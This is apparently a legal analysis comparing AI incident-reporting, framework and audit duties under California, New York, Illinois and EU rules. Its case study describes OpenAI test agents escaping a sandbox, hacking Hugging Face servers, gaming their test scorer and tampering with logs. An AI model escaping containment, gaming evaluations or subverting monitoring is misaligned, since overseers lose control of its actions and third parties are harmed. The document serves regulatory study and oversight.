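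On the narrowest reading, the rule would only add a deadline to existing reporting duties. Private companies seldom have a general duty to warn the police of a danger, so in many emergencies a developer would not have to report anything within 24 hours. That fits badly with the words "shall disclose". Under the other two readings, the rule does more than add a deadline, and a developer can satisfy both by phoning the police and checking for sector-specific reporting laws.

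In California and New York, a developer that makes a 24-hour emergency disclosure probably still has to report to the regulator. Both acts make their ordinary deadlines "subject to" the 24-hour rule, which a developer might read as letting an emergency call replace the report. But both also describe an "initial report" that the developer may amend, and both require the regulator to review the reports it gets. Illinois omits "subject to", so both duties clearly apply there. The acts don't list what an emergency disclosure must contain, which suggests that a phone call is enough.

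### The EU's deadlines

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's data protection law uses the same phrase for data breaches but adds a target of 72 hours. The AI Act sets no specific deadline for models, so the day counts that commentators quote come from Commitment 9 of the Code's safety chapter.

| Harm that the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
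|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The deadlines apply "save in exceptional circumstances", which the Code doesn't define. They also apply when a signatory only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm. A signatory has twice as long to report a death as a stolen model. The Code doesn't explain this difference, but it probably reflects how much an authority can still do. A report can't undo a death, but it can help other companies protect themselves against an attack in progress.

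The deadline is counted from when the signatory becomes aware of its model's *involvement*, which can be before it suspects that the model caused anything. Suppose a signatory learns on 1 March that a man who died had asked its chatbot about his medication, and on 9 March it finds that the chatbot's answer probably caused his death. On a literal reading, the ten days began on 1 March, so the signatory has two days left when the death becomes reportable. The signatory could reasonably invoke exceptional circumstances, or interpret "involvement" as a role in the death.

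Elsewhere the Code gives signatories five "business days" to send updated model reports, so the plain "days" for incidents are presumably calendar days. EU legislation has had a general rule since 1971 that any period of two days or more must include at least two working days. Because it is unclear whether this rule covers a voluntary code, a signatory that learns of a disrupted power grid on a Friday evening should plan to report by Sunday.

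After the initial report, the signatory must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. None of the three states requires any follow-up.

A provider that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, is still bound by Article 55 and must show that it complies by other adequate means. It could report a death after 12 days and argue that the delay was not undue because it needed the time to establish what had happened. The AI Office would probably use the Code's ten days as a benchmark, so the provider would have to justify the other two. Article 55's requirement to report "without undue delay" can also be stricter than the Code. A provider that knew every relevant fact on the first day and reported a death on the ninth would meet the Code's deadline but struggle to justify the delay.

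Article 73 of the Act sets separate deadlines for providers of high-risk AI systems, which include some products for hiring, policing and running infrastructure. These providers generally have 15 days to report an incident, but 10 for a death and 2 for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The Code also has deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days, but its five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches has no equivalent in Article 73. Reports under Article 73 go to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened.

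One event can require both kinds of report. Suppose a firm builds a safety controller for a gas network on another company's systemic-risk model, and the controller fails and kills a worker. Once the high-risk rules apply to the firm, it must report the death to the national authority within ten days. The model's provider must report separately to the AI Office, but its ten days may start later because it may not learn of the death until the firm contacts it or the news is published.

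### What a report contains

A state report can be very short. The reporting forms in all three states must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. The required items don't expressly include the model's name, the number of victims, the cause or the developer's response, although a plain statement would be hard to write without some of these. In California, developers submit the report through an online portal that also takes reports from the public, according to the California Office of Emergency Services page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

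Developers may amend a state report when they learn more, but they don't have to. If a developer reports one injury and later discovers 30 more from the same incident, no provision clearly requires it to correct the figure. New York's office could add such a requirement, because its rulemaking power allows it to consider requiring "post-critical safety incident information."

The Code's initial report has seven items:

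- the start and end dates of the incident
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events that led to it
- the model involved
- the available material on how the model was involved
- what the signatory has done or intends to do in response
- what it recommends that the authorities do

The final report adds an analysis of the root cause, including the model's outputs and the inputs that produced them, and any related patterns found in monitoring. A signatory that lacks some of this information must say in its report what is missing. A developer could write the state report in an hour, while the Code's final report needs engineers, lawyers and often help from the company that deployed the model.

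### Who can read the reports

The public can't get an incident report through a records request in any of the three states, though each state will publish anonymised summaries. The three acts differ more in which officials can read the reports.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | May receive it, but the act doesn't specify when | Office must consider sending it | Receives it directly |
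| Other recipients | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | Any other governmental entity | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies |
| Risk to trade secrets and security | Officials must strongly consider it | Office may consider it | Officials must strongly consider it |
| Exempt after being passed on | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |

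In Illinois, a developer sends its first report of an incident to the official who can sue the developer. This might make lawyers more cautious about what the report contains, especially because none of the state acts includes the Code's statement that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing.

New York's office has the widest discretion to share reports, since "other governmental entities" could include a city or even a foreign government. New York's act is also the only state act that keeps a report exempt from disclosure after the office shares it. This exemption can't bind federal agencies. Their copies fall under the Freedom of Information Act, which has its own exception for confidential commercial information.

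The exemptions cover only reports submitted to the state's AI regulator and, in Illinois, to the Attorney General. Whether a police department could withhold an emergency disclosure would depend on the ordinary public records exceptions, such as those for investigations. The exemptions also apply only to public records requests, so a victim who sues the developer could still ask the court to make it hand over its own copy.

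Under the European Commission's safety chapter, the AI Office will handle reports in line with Article 78 of the Act, which requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The article allows authorities to exchange such information with regulators outside the EU if the two have a confidentiality arrangement. The AI Office could therefore share a report with an American regulator only after making such an arrangement with it.

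### One incident on the calendar

To see how the deadlines fall, suppose that at 6 p.m. on Friday, 8 January 2027, a large frontier developer that has signed the Code learns that a gang has copied the weights of one of its frontier models. It also learns that the gang's ransomware has locked the computers of a hospital in Lyon, and that a patient died while being moved elsewhere. The ransomware contains traces typical of the model's code. At 6 p.m. on Thursday, 14 January, the developer's investigators confirm that the model wrote the ransomware and that the attack led to the death. A death in France can count under the state laws because their definitions don't limit where a death must occur.

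| Report | If Friday's facts start the clock | If Thursday's confirmation starts it |
|---|---|---|
| Police or other authority, if lives are still at risk (24 hours) | Saturday 9 January, 6 p.m. | Friday 15 January, 6 p.m. |
| New York and Illinois (72 hours) | Monday 11 January, 6 p.m. | Sunday 17 January, 6 p.m. |
| EU Code, stolen weights (5 days) | Wednesday 13 January | Tuesday 19 January |
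| EU Code, death (10 days) | Monday 18 January | Sunday 24 January |
| California (15 days) | Saturday 23 January, extended to Monday 25 January | Friday 29 January |

In New York and Illinois, the developer probably has enough information on Friday for a reasonable belief, because it knows about the theft, the attack and the death, and has evidence connecting them. So its reports there are due three days before the investigators finish. The EU deadline for the stolen weights also runs from Friday, because the developer is certain about the theft and doesn't need to know who wrote the ransomware. California is the only place where it could plausibly count from Thursday, when the investigators finish. Even if it counts from Friday there, it will have the confirmed findings for more than a week before the report is due.

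If the hospital's systems couldn't be restored, the two-day deadline for critical infrastructure might apply, which would make the first EU report due on Sunday, 10 January. The developer probably wouldn't know by then whether the damage was irreversible.

If the developer sends its first EU report on 13 January, its intermediate report is due by 10 February. If the incident is resolved on 1 March, the final report is due by 30 April.

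If the developer knows only about the theft on Friday and learns of the death the following Thursday, the order changes and the EU deadline comes before any state's. The report on the stolen weights is still due to the AI Office on Wednesday, 13 January, but New York's and Illinois's deadlines move to Sunday, 17 January.

### Following the shortest deadline everywhere

A company that built its reporting procedures around New York's law alone would miss the Code's five-day deadline for a theft of model weights that hasn't hurt anyone, because New York's current definition doesn't require a report of such a theft. Lawyers often suggest that a company covered by several reporting laws should build its procedures around the strictest one, and JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* suggests that the gap between 72 hours and 15 days may lead companies to design their incident response around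 New York's standard. But it describes the repealed version of the RAISE Act, which required reports of events that showed an increased risk of critical harm, including some compromises of model weights.

Among the three states, following the shortest deadline is good advice. Their definitions of a critical safety incident are nearly identical, so an event reportable in New York is almost always reportable in California. A developer covered by all three laws gains little by waiting another 12 days to report to California, because New York's office can share the report with any other government body.

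The advice to follow the 72-hour rule works less well when it includes the EU. A death caused by a model's medical advice is a serious incident there but probably not reportable in any of the three states. A provider that applied the 72-hour rule would have to report the death to the AI Office a week earlier than the Code requires. If a model deceives its developer, the developer may have to report it to the three states within their deadlines, while the AI Office would normally expect at most an updated model report. The 72-hour rule would also be too slow for incidents involving critical infrastructure, which the Code requires providers to report within two days.

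Early reports are also more likely to be wrong. Suppose a developer has 40 suspected incidents in a year, and a ten-day investigation would show that four are real. If it reported every suspicion within 72 hours, 36 of its 40 reports would be false alarms, and regulators would have to read them all. The New York and Illinois triggers reduce this problem, because a vague suspicion isn't a reasonable belief. The state laws also excuse misleading statements about catastrophic risk that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a developer that makes an honest mistake in a report faces little risk under the rule on false statements.

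A developer that reports an event that clearly isn't a critical safety incident may lose confidentiality, because the state exemptions cover a report "of a critical safety incident". The risk is lower in California and Illinois because, unlike New York, they encourage voluntary reports about less powerful models in the same provisions that create the reporting duty. A company that reported the medical-advice death to New York's office as a precaution might have to rely on the ordinary exceptions to keep the report private.

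A better internal rule is to classify events within the shortest deadline and report them within each law's own deadline. Within two days of a suspected incident, the developer would decide which definitions the incident might meet and when each reporting period began. It would then report to all three states together, and to the AI Office on the Code's schedule. This takes more legal work than a single 72-hour rule, but it avoids sending regulators reports of events that their laws don't cover.

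### Reporting once under a federal standard

The state laws let a federal reporting rule replace their own deadlines. California's Office of Emergency Services and New York's office may each designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to or stricter than the state's. A developer that declares its intent to follow the designated rule then meets the state's reporting duty by complying with it, and violates the state law if it fails to comply.

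A federal deadline of ten days would be stricter than California's and much looser than New York's or Illinois's. California could therefore accept it, while the other two would have trouble calling it equivalent. New York, unlike California and Illinois, also requires a developer using this route to send the state's office a copy of each federal report at the same time, so the office would still learn of every incident.

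Illinois offers developers broader relief, since following a designated federal rule can count as compliance with the whole act, including the framework and the audit. To qualify, however, the rule must also require independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting. A federal rule that required only incident reports could therefore qualify in New York and California but leave the Illinois deadline in place.

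## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion under each law

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI traced it to its own agents, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026.

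The agents ran on two models: GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product whose safeguards OpenAI had reduced for the test, and an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The research model did most of the hacking. Both are assumed here to have taken more than 10^26 operations to train, since the state laws would not apply otherwise.

### California

Two of California's four kinds of critical safety incident, weight theft and loss of control, count only if someone dies or is hurt. No deaths or injuries are known, so neither applies, even though OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense. The legislature chose this limit, and according to the California State Assembly's committee analysis, amendments to SB 53 narrowed some categories to incidents that actually result in harm.

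The entry on catastrophic risk is a closer call. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is one of the listed behaviours. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. But by all public accounts, the damage was far below $1 billion. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions and found that customers' other models, datasets and packages were unaffected, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. An attorney general could argue that the risk materialised anyway, because many companies download software from Hugging Face and tampered files could have spread widely, but that argument treats possible harm as if it had occurred.

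Deception is the only entry the event could plausibly have met. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour with two METR researchers. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents worked together for days to trick the program that scored their test into accepting cheats, and that they tried to tamper with logs. Logs are a form of monitoring, so the tampering looks like an attempt to subvert OpenAI's monitoring through deception.

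The exception for tests probably doesn't help OpenAI, because it covers tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and this one measured hacking skill. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exception too broadly when it says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

OpenAI has two better arguments. The first is that the agents were cheating on a test, and a scoring program is not a control on the model. This argument is weak if the agents tampered with logs that OpenAI used to monitor them. The second is that the deception did not show "materially increased" catastrophic risk, because the agents pursued a narrow goal with safeguards reduced, in conditions that no customer would meet. This is harder to answer, although a model that attacks an unrelated company to pass a test is surely more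 worrying than its developer had believed.

The state disagreed, with Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, telling a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. He spoke 16 days before the investigators published their findings on the logs. The office later told the site that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but it doesn't address the deception entry.

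### The European Union

The break-in fits the Code of Practice much more easily. As a signatory, OpenAI has to report serious cybersecurity breaches. Its agents took control of servers at a company that had no part in the test, so it would be hard to call the breach minor.

It is less clear whether the intrusion meets the Act's own definition. Hugging Face is probably not critical infrastructure, and nobody's health suffered. The theft of credentials and private files might count as serious harm to property, though the owners still have their copies. The agents also copied rows from private datasets. If those rows contained Europeans' personal data, the copying may have infringed data protection law, which protects a fundamental right.

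The dispute is mostly about whether the Act applied to the test, since Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Hardwareluxx reports that specialists therefore consider the Act inapplicable. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, which the official says happened with Hugging Face.

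Article 2(8) gives the official some support because it does not exclude testing in real-world conditions from the Act. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory to gather data, and an escape is not a trial. The argument would also have the odd result that a provider acquired its duties at the moment it lost control of the model.

The Commission has a simpler argument for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the exclusion covers work before a model reaches the market and this model was already on sale. According to OpenAI, one agent running on it executed code on a Hugging Face production server, and another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. The Commission's guidelines treat a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model, so reducing the safeguards would not have made GPT-5.6 Sol an unreleased model. OpenAI could reply that the research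 model drove the attack and that GPT-5.6 Sol's part was small. That might make the breach less serious, but the exclusion still wouldn't apply to GPT-5.6 Sol.

The research model is harder for the Commission to reach. If OpenAI made it from the same pre-training run as GPT-5.6 Sol, the guidelines would treat the two as one model and the difficulty would disappear. OpenAI describes the research model as "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol, which doesn't establish whether they share a pre-training run.

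### New York and Illinois, had their laws applied

New York and Illinois use the same four entries as California, so the result would again depend on deception. New York's law also has a territorial limit. GPT-5.6 Sol would fall within it because it has customers there. The research model never left OpenAI, so it would fall within the limit only if, for example, staff in New York had worked on it.

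New York's repealed text would have fit the intrusion better. Its reportable incidents included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, if the event gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even when nobody had been hurt. Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would also have covered the attack.

### When reports would have been due

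OpenAI's chronology contains four dates on which a reporting period could have begun. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in OpenAI's research network. Staff linked the activity to the hacking test but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July they found that someone had gained administrator-level control of an internal server, and they revoked the agents' credentials. Another alert followed on 19 July, and the link to Hugging Face emerged on 20 July.

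The table shows when each report would have been due if the event on that date had qualified.

| What OpenAI learned | California (15 days) | New York and Illinois (72 hours) | EU Code, cybersecurity breach (5 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June: suspicious activity linked to the test | 12 July, a Sunday, extended to 13 July | 30 June | 2 July |
| 5 July: internal server compromised | 20 July | 8 July | 10 July |
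| 19 July: new alert | 3 August | 22 July | 24 July |
| 20 July: link to Hugging Face | 4 August | 23 July | 25 July |

Only the last row concerns the break-in at Hugging Face. For the earlier dates to apply, OpenAI would have had to conclude that its agents' conduct on its own network was reportable. The strongest case is for the compromise of 5 July, as a serious breach under the Code, and a report on it would have been due the day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the Commission official's position excludes events that stay inside a test, so on that view OpenAI did not have to report anything until the agents got out.

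The choice of date would be most contentious in Illinois, where the period begins when a developer learns enough facts for a reasonable belief. OpenAI wrote that in early July the significance of the agents' message board was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as OpenAI missing several warnings and failing to act on them. If a court attributed the staff's knowledge to the company, the leaders' failure to see the board's significance would not excuse it. But the staff would still have needed facts pointing to deception and increased catastrophic risk, and a network alert alone would hardly have been enough.

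In California, OpenAI could argue for a later date than any in the table. If it discovered the deception only when investigators studied the logs, the 15 days could have begun as late as 26 August, when both reports came out. The deadline would then have been 10 September, more than seven weeks after OpenAI told the public about the attack.

### What OpenAI reported and how regulators responded

Officials said on 31 July that both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, informed the European Commission before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July, so it met the Code's 25 July deadline if its contact with the Commission counted as an initial report. An intermediate report would then have been due within four weeks. KQED reports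 that OpenAI also told Bloomberg it had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the hack. Members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI, with little success, according to Mission Local. Bonta's investigation doesn't depend on whether SB 53 required a report, because he can also enforce California's other laws.

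The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, which is probably too late, because Borak (2026) reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. More than 30 companies received requests, which The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of released models. According to Mondaq, the requests to more than 30 companies were about missing summaries of training data, so the figure gives little indication of how many developers the Commission questioned on safety.

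The Commission did not name the recipients at first. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, identified OpenAI and Anthropic in an interview that dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October. She said several Chinese companies had also received binding requests.

According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen later said that the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic a second round of questions on 6 November, about how many incidents had occurred and which of them were in Europe. She confirmed that both companies had reported incidents, but said that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Each report under the Code covers one incident or a group of similar ones, so a regulator could receive every required report and still not know how often models escape.

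On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has found no breach so far.

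OpenAI has asked California to widen SB 53 so that developers monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The Hugging Face attack would fit that description, and no one would have to prove deception or estimate catastrophic risk.

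### What confidentiality keeps unknown

The public doesn't know whether OpenAI sent California a report. Snow's statement means the state thought none was due, but OpenAI could have filed one as a precaution. A public records request can't settle the question, and even the copies that legislators and the governor receive may have trade secrets redacted (CalMatters, 2025). Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was "unclear" whether anyone was complying with the law.

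OpenAI's reports to the AI Office are confidential too, so outsiders don't know which day it sent the first one, whether that report mentioned the 5 July compromise, or how the company has responded since. The Commission's position on the testing exclusion is known only from an unnamed official's remarks.

The independent investigation is good evidence on whether the agents deceived OpenAI, but it too leaves open when OpenAI discovered the deception, and therefore when a report was due. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days between them at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text. But the period they examined ended on 13 July, and Mission Local reports that they agreed not to assess how well OpenAI investigated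 the incident.

### A slower case: the Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI's agents also gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the access in August and reported it to the government on 10 September. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) mentions it among the company's other incidents.

The state laws probably required no report, because access to a website doesn't injure anyone and there is no public evidence that the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that raised catastrophic risk. The Code doesn't require injury or deception if the breach was serious, and it doesn't require the victims of a cybersecurity breach to be in the EU. OpenAI could respond with the Commission official's argument that the Act applies to a model that escapes from a test only if the model affects the EU market. Breaching an Australian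 government portal is a poor example of such an effect.

If the access had qualified everywhere, the 72-hour deadline would have expired by 3 September and the Code's five-day deadline by 5 September, even if OpenAI learned of the access as late as 31 August. A report on 10 September would have met California's deadline only if OpenAI learned of the access on or after 26 August. The weeks between June and August would not count against OpenAI under any state law.

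Telling Australia would not have satisfied the ordinary reporting duty under any of the four laws. None of them requires a developer to tell the organisation its model broke into. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it linked its model to the intrusion, but it could have complied with SB 53 without doing so.

A rule requiring prompt reporting also does little if the developer isn't looking for incidents. Virkkunen said companies are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing. According to Hardwareluxx, Anthropic found its three intrusions by reviewing more than 140,000 past test runs. None of the three state laws requires a developer to do such a review.

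## Published frameworks, model reports and regular filings

Besides reporting incidents when they occur, developers must provide documents on a regular schedule and with each release.

### What a framework must describe

A large frontier developer's framework covers the same ten topics in California, New York and Illinois:

- how it uses national, international and industry standards
- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk
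- the mitigations it applies after those assessments
- how it reviews assessments and mitigations before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company
- its use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations
- when it updates the framework, and when a modified model needs a new transparency report
- how it secures unreleased weights
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
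- its internal governance
- how it manages risks from internal use

California requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" these topics. Section 1421 of New York's General Business Law, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements*, requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The words "in detail" probably matter more than the difference in verbs, though "handles" suggests actual practice, while a developer could describe an approach by stating principles.

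OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance document for California and the EU, says little about third parties beyond stating that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" and listing the forms this input may take. That probably satisfies California's requirement to describe an approach. In New York, the attorney general could object that the passage would be equally true of a company that never consulted anyone, and ask which models outside experts test and when.

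Vague wording is also harder to enforce, because a developer can hardly violate a statement about what it "may" do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a developer violating its own framework under SB 53.

New York's wording doesn't require stronger safeguards. In their guide to reporting on internal use, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues call the two states' texts "substantially identical" and point out that neither sets a minimum standard for the developer's plan. A developer could satisfy both by describing weak safeguards in detail. The difference is therefore small, but a developer with a vague framework should rewrite it before New York's duties begin. New York's office could also specify by rule how much detail it expects.

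### Reviewing and changing a framework

All three states require a large developer to review its framework at least once a year. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The 30 days allow a developer to act on a change to its framework before the public can read it. For example, a developer that drops its requirement for outside testing on 1 March 2027 and releases a model without that testing on 10 March can wait until 31 March to publish the change. The model's transparency report would still give readers a hint on 10 March, because it must summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved.

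The Code of Practice sets stricter deadlines, though only for the regulator's benefit. Under the European Commission text, a signatory must give the AI Office unredacted access to its framework and each update within five business days of approving it. The signatory must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market.

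The Code's yearly review also covers more than the reviews in the state laws, which cover only the framework document. The signatory assesses whether the framework will suit its models over the next 12 months and whether it has followed the framework, including every instance in which it didn't. Unlike the state laws, the Code also requires a "state-of-the-art" framework, which it defines as going beyond best practice, and estimates of when the developer's models will reach higher risk tiers.

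### The report on each model

Every frontier developer must publish the seven basic items, such as release date and intended uses, before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer must add summaries of four things:

- its assessments of catastrophic risks from the model
- the results
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved
- other steps it took to follow its framework

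A system card that contains the required information is enough. The second of the Illinois bill's four Senate amendments, dated 19 May 2026, would also have large developers provide the summaries in a machine-readable format, so that others can verify claims about models more easily.

The Code's equivalent is the Model Report, which the signatory writes for the AI Office.

| | State transparency report | Code's Model Report |
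|---|---|---|
| Reader | The public | The AI Office |
| Deadline | Before or at deployment | By the time the model goes on the market |
| Test results | Summaries, from large developers only | All relevant results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation |
| Reasons for releasing the model | Not required | Detailed justification that the risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which it would no longer hold |
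| Outside evaluators | Extent of their involvement | Their available reports, or a justification for using none |
| Future plans | Not required | How the developer intends to develop the model over the next six months |
| Updates | New report for a substantially modified version | When something undermines the justification, and normally every six months for the most capable models |

The row on reasons is the most important. In California, a large developer could disclose that a model had reached its highest risk threshold and still release it, if its framework allowed that. A signatory of the Code must either conclude that the risks are acceptable or add mitigations and assess the model again.

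Under the Code, a signatory that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can send an interim Model Report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days late. For example, if a developer notifies the Commission of its first systemic-risk model on Monday, 3 May 2027, and releases it on 1 September, it must approve its framework by 31 May and give the AI Office access to it by 7 June. The full Model Report is due on 1 September, or on 22 September if the developer sends an interim report. If the model is above 10^26 operations, a transparency report would also be due by 1 September in the three states, with no extension.

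The Code's signatories publish summaries of these documents only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that, under the Code's criteria, is similarly safe to or safer than one they have already assessed. The public may therefore learn more from the state laws, although the AI Office knows far more about a model than any American state does. Europeans can also read what developers publish on their websites under the state laws.

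### Summaries of risks from internal use

Large frontier developers must also send the state confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months by default. In California, according to the GovBuddy text, a developer can choose "another reasonable schedule" by informing the Office of Emergency Services in writing. New York appears to require its office's agreement to a different schedule. The Illinois amendment includes the words "agreed upon by the Agency", but they may refer only to written updates to the schedule.

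A long interval between filings could make the summaries nearly useless as warnings. Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. With quarterly filings, a developer could have told the state about such a model on 31 March, a week before the announcement. With a single yearly filing in December, the state would have received the summary almost nine months after the announcement.

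A quarterly schedule does not guarantee a new summary every quarter, because the duty is to summarise "any assessment" and no state specifies how often a developer must make one. A developer that assesses internal risks every January might have nothing to send for the rest of the year. The frequency of assessments depends on what the developer has promised in its framework.

The statutes don't specify what a summary contains either. Delaney and colleagues propose a common format covering two dangers, a model that acts harmfully on its own and an employee who misuses or steals one. For each, the developer would report on means, motive and opportunity. For a model, evidence of means would include its scores on software engineering tests, evidence of motive would come from "honeypot" tests that tempt it to misbehave, and evidence of opportunity would cover its permissions and how closely staff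 monitor it. For employees, the evidence would include security vetting and how many people have each level of access. The employee evidence would go to regulators in a confidential annex, since a thief could use it as a guide.

Delaney and colleagues also propose a new report whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. This would solve the timing problem better than any fixed interval, but they acknowledge that parts of their guide go beyond the legal minimum.

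Some developers already publish similar material. Anthropic says it releases Risk Reports every three to six months and that independent outsiders review them. It says the reports cover threats, mitigations and its decisions on whether to continue development. A six-month interval could count as a reasonable schedule in California, but in New York the company would probably need the office's consent to use it.

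Under the Code, the Model Report must describe how the signatory has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and how it protects the model against insiders. The Code has no separate filing on internal use.

### Illinois's yearly audit

The 19 May amendment details how the audits due from 2028 will work, though the legislature may have changed some of these rules before the final vote.

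The auditor checks compliance with the section of the law that covers frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries, false statements and redactions. A different section covers incident reports, so the auditor would not directly check whether the developer reported an incident on time. But the framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, and the auditor can check whether the developer followed that procedure.

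The audit compares a developer's conduct with its own framework and does not test whether the safeguards are good enough, so its value depends on how specific the framework is. An auditor could never find that OpenAI had departed from its statement that it "may" consult experts. Comparing conduct with a written promise is less subjective than judging whether a model is safe, which partly answers TechNet's objection that auditors would have to make subjective judgments. Auditors must still use some judgment, because the report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied" and assess its internal controls in detail.

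Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the amendment doesn't require it to change auditors after a set number of years, so an auditor that wants the next year's contract has some reason to be lenient.

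Auditors must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require them to work on its premises and may restrict their note-taking. Their report must explain material deviations, recommend improvements, describe the method and any conflicts of interest, and name the people who did the work. The lead auditor must sign it.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General. Officials who ask for the report also get a redacted copy. The amendment exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests, even though it never requires a developer to give the state one.

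### Redactions and records

California, New York and Illinois have the same redaction rule. A developer can remove material from a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

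The state laws require only summaries of risk assessments, so a developer can often leave out an awkward test result without marking or explaining a redaction. The rule against misleading statements limits this, but an omission has to be fairly serious to make a whole summary misleading. New York's "in detail" requirement applies only to the framework, not to these summaries.

Under the Code, the AI Office gets the Model Report without redactions unless a national security law requires them. Signatories can remove more from the public summary, and they don't have to say what is missing.

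The laws differ more on records. The state rule requires developers to keep only what they redacted, so a developer that publishes its documents in full has no duty under it to keep anything, including the test data behind its summaries. The Code requires signatories to keep detailed descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safety mitigations for at least ten years after release, and to keep track of key decisions about risk. A developer that releases a model in June 2027 must therefore keep its European records until at least June 2037, but it could discard its American records by mid-2032 or might never have had to create any. The Illinois amendment partly closes this gap by requiring a developer to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

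### How developers combine the documents

A single text can serve both the Code and the state laws, and METR has published a template for one, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). METR first based the template on the Code. In November 2025 it revised the template to cover SB 53 as well, adding a section on internal-use reports and marking which passages came from which law. Much of the rest still came from the Code.

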